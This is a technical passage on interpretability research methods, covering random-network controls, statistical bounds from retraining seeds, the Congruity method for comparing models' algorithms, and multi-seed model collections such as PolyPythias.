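A study that finds no difference between two circuits should report the smallest difference its test could have detected. For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. Their results therefore don't rule out smaller differences.

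### Networks with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for chance. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT language model with random weights. A probe still predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative, because a random network passes on some information about which words are in the text.

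Researchers can turn such networks into a significance test. Suppose they analyse the trained network and B random ones in exactly the same way, and the trained network gets the highest score. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it would come first is therefore

1/(B + 1),

which is 4.8% for 20 random networks.

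A comparison with fully random weights is an easy test to pass, and other controls are more specific. Randomizing the weights in one block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method could fit arbitrary labels. Several of these controls need no more than one pass through the network, so they are practical even for large models.

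A control based on a single random draw can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared disabling selected attention heads with disabling random heads in the same layers. In the language model Pythia 1B, the first random set gave a score of 36%, but eight further sets averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. In OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical. The paper recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect.

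### Retraining, one change at a time

Each kind of retraining supports a different claim. If the mechanism reappears when the network is retrained from new starting weights, it is not specific to one initialisation. If it also reappears with new data orders, it does not depend on one particular order. Testing new architectures and datasets can broaden the claim, but a failure then has more possible causes, so changing one factor at a time makes it easier to explain. In the permutation-tracking experiments, changing only the order of the training examples was sometimes enough to change the algorithm.

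The report should name the population of models that the runs represent. Biderman and colleagues compare this to the Bender Rule, a convention in language research that requires researchers to name the languages they studied. Many studies of "language models" examine models whose training data is at least 90% English. Similarly, ten seeds of a small Pythia model represent models trained by that recipe, not language models in general.

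### How much a number of runs can show

Suppose that n new runs all show the mechanism, and let p be the share of possible runs that would not. The probability that all n runs show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The approximation is close to the exact value for 50 runs (6%) but too high for five runs (60%).

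| New runs, all showing the mechanism | 95% upper bound on the share of runs without it | Chance of missing a rival that 10% of runs learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% |

If an explanation holds in all five runs tested, it is unlikely that most runs use a different algorithm, but a large minority still could. The explanation would have to hold in 59 out of 59 runs to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that use a different algorithm below 5%.

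The run where a researcher discovered the mechanism should not count towards n, because the researcher chose the hypothesis to fit it. Someone who has interpreted only one trained model has n = 0 and therefore no statistical bound. Bali and colleagues trained five models at the size of GPT-2 small. If a researcher found a mechanism in one of them and confirmed it in the other four, the bound would be 53%. They also trained 50 models of a smaller design, and confirming a mechanism found in one of those in the other 49 would give a bound of 5.9%. Their head-matching scores are graded, so the researcher would also need to decide beforehand what score counts as a match.

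If some runs disagree, the bound is higher. One exception in 50 runs gives an upper bound of about 9%, and two exceptions in ten give about 51%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent samples from the stated population. A study that compares all 36 pairs of nine runs still has only nine independent samples. The figures also assume that the test for the mechanism is accurate. A test that finds the mechanism even in random networks will find it in every trained run too, and the resulting bound will be meaningless.

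### Congruity: comparing models without naming their algorithm

So far, the procedure requires a specific explanation to look for in each run. In March 2026, Sun and Toneva published a method called *Congruity* that tests whether two models share an algorithm without saying what it is. It relies on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can't list all those networks, so they generate variants of each model instead:

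1. Identify components of model 1 that don't affect its answers on the task. Alter them to make variants that should still use the same algorithm. Do the same for model 2.
2. Take two variants of model 1 and one variant of model 2. Record a 1 if the two variants of model 1 are at least as similar to each other as the first of them is to the variant of model 2. Otherwise record a 0.
3. Repeat the comparison with the models' roles reversed.
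4. Repeat all this many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average results in the two directions.

The score is

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so p₁ and p₂ are both ½ and the score is 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the score is 0.

To measure similarity, Sun and Toneva join the activations of all a model's layers into one list, H. The distance between two models is

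d = max( min ‖AH₁ − H₂‖, min ‖H₁ − BH₂‖ ),

where each minimum is over linear maps that do not lengthen any vector. This distance ignores rotations, so two runs that differ only in their coordinates have a distance of zero.

The score is flawed because it also equals 1 when p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, although the two sets of variants are then easy to tell apart. This could happen if model 1's variants were nearly identical and model 2's were scattered around them in many directions. For example, points at distance 1 from a centre in perpendicular directions are 1.41 apart, so each is closer to the centre than to any other point. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal such cases.

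### Calibration and results on language models

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on their six hand-written procedures for checking that a list of numbers has no gaps or repeats. One procedure sorts the numbers in descending order, adds 0, 1 and 2 to them in turn, and checks that the results are equal, so the list 3, 1, 2 becomes 3, 3, 3. Another sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. A counting procedure replaces each number with how many others are smaller, which turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 0, 1, and checks for repeats.

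The 100 variants of each procedure had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all were at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between variants of the same procedure, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore matched networks that used the same algorithm, even when their depths and widths were very different. But the researchers built these variants from known algorithms, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can generate valid variants of a model whose algorithm is unknown.

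Comparing GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification required identifying the heads that matter for the task, which was done using earlier studies. Ten variants of each model were made by giving the remaining heads activations from a sentence with the names exchanged. The comparison used the models' representations on 200 sentences. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13.

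This matches earlier findings that the two families' circuits differ. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their representations less similar even if they used the same algorithm. Two Pythia models also had unexpectedly high scores with one GPT-2 model, which Sun and Toneva cannot fully explain. The comparison covered different sizes and families, so it doesn't show what score to expect from two seeds of the same model.

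There is also no fixed score above which two models count as the same. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels parts of speech, and the score for all tokens together was 0.48, higher than the average score between two different sorting procedures. A score is therefore easier to interpret when compared with scores from the same experiment for pairs known to share an algorithm and pairs known not to.

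### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also derive bounds that connect representations to algorithms. Their distance between two algorithms, D, is how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The spread κ of an algorithm is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. The upper bound is

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω.

The distance between the two models' representations is d, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between their outputs. Each δ measures the error in using linear maps to convert a model's layers into its output and back. The last term, ω, accounts for details of the circuit that the representations leave out.

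The bound can show that two algorithms are close only if both spreads are small. If researchers accept any alignment map, the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified returns. The spreads are then as large as they can be, so similar representations are almost no evidence that the algorithms are close.

A lower bound should show that models with sufficiently different representations use different algorithms. Sun and Toneva's lower bound is

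D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(L + 1),

where L measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representation. But they also prove, under the same assumptions, that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and the bound excludes nothing, because a distance can't be negative anyway.

A third result shows that the Congruity score may fail to separate two different algorithms when variants of one differ widely from each other, or when a variant of one happens to resemble a variant of the other. The theorems help explain when Congruity should work, but the evidence that it does comes mainly from the experiments.

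### Does Congruity depend on which circuit you start from?

To make variants, researchers have to know which components they can change without affecting the algorithm. One difficulty with using a circuit to identify them is that a model can have many circuits. Sun and Toneva say it is enough to list components that are individually unimportant, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit.

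But components that are unimportant individually may matter together. GPT-2 could do without any one edge of the chain that Chen and colleagues found, but not without two. Researchers therefore have to check that the model still performs the task after they change all the supposedly unimportant components at once. Even if it does, its algorithm may have changed, because a model with two mechanisms, each enough to perform the task, gives the same answers when one is disabled.

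The choice of circuit also determines the variants. If one search finds mechanism A and another finds mechanism B in the same model, variants based on the first search keep A and alter B, while variants based on the second keep B and alter A. This choice may have little effect on the score if A and B perform the same function in different places, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying circuits, but it could change the result if the mechanisms are functionally unrelated, like the circuits from different settings in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

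Researchers can test whether the starting circuit matters by comparing a model with itself. They would make one set of variants from each circuit and calculate the Congruity between the sets. A score near 1, with p₁ and p₂ both near ½, would suggest that the starting circuit makes little difference. If the score were low, a similarly low score between two runs would not be evidence that the runs use different algorithms.

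Researchers still have to choose a level of detail when they use congruity. Sun and Toneva explain that this level depends on which changes researchers allow when they make variants. If they allow larger changes, more networks count as implementations of the same algorithm.

### What may carry over from one model to another

Two runs may share some aspects of a mechanism but not others. Researchers can use Trott's five kinds of correspondence to specify which part of an explanation they expect to generalise.

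| Kind of correspondence | What a general claim would predict | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some component does the same job in every model | Heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Development | The component appears at a similar point in training | Previous-token heads, at around step 1,000 in Pythia |
| Position | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Previous-token heads, in layer 3 or 4 of the smallest Pythia model |
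| Relations | It connects to other components in the same way | Induction heads, which work with previous-token heads |
| Configuration | It occupies a corresponding region of weight space or activation space | Features that match after a rotation |

A monitor that reads a particular head in layer 4 may fail on the next training run, because the head with the same function may form elsewhere. Engineers can instead rebuild the monitor by searching each new model for a head with that function, which can work wherever the head forms.

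Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to recur if they operate directly on tokens and clearly help with the training objective. Induction heads meet both conditions, and they recur across models with similar functions, timing, connections and depth. The suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few simple and unusually well-studied mechanisms.

One objection is that automated tools could soon interpret every new model from scratch, which would make general claims unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how those models are similar and how they differ. The objection is stronger for a company that only wants to monitor its current model, provided the tools give reliable results when repeated on that model.

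### When retraining costs too much

Few research groups can retrain a large language model even once, so ready-made collections of runs are the best substitute. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new runs of Pythia models in *PolyPythias*, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes. The paper also describes three other collections.

| Collection | Runs | Saved stages of training | Main limitation |
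|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters | 154 per run | No large models |
| MultiBERTs | 25 of one size | 28, for 5 of the runs | BERT is not trained to continue text |
| GPT-2 collection | 10 across two sizes (124 and 355 million parameters) | 600 per run | Only two sizes |
| Llama 2 collection | 10 with 7 billion parameters | 21 analysed | Not public |

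Even if ten runs all agree, up to 26% of runs could still differ from them, at 95% confidence. Each PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, so a difference between runs can't be traced to either one alone.

Similar accuracy is not enough to show that two runs behave alike. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, but by the end of training, agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions had a kappa of only about 0.5. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in training error and lower final accuracy. A researcher who wants to exclude such runs should set the exclusion rule before looking for the mechanism, and limit the claim to runs that train normally.

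Training many seeds is more feasible with small models, but the results may not apply to larger ones. Some patterns carry over between sizes. van der Wal and colleagues found that three measures of how linguistic information develops in the activations followed very similar paths at different sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Trott found that the development of previous-token heads correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. But Bali and colleagues found that middle layers were less stable in deeper models, so a study of shallow models may overestimate how well attention heads match in deep ones. Training a few seeds at each of several sizes would show whether agreement rises or falls with scale.

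Using checkpoints, the saved stages of one run, takes even less compute. They show whether a mechanism appears when the behaviour does, and whether it persists afterwards. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what a model would have memorised by the end of training. However, all the checkpoints come from one seed, so even a hundred of them count as one run in the bound.

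Early checkpoints may also fail to show that a run is unusual. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify the two outliers among the largest models from statistics of the weights during training, even with a method fitted to most of the smaller sizes. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict outliers reliably, and stopping a bad run that late would save little compute.
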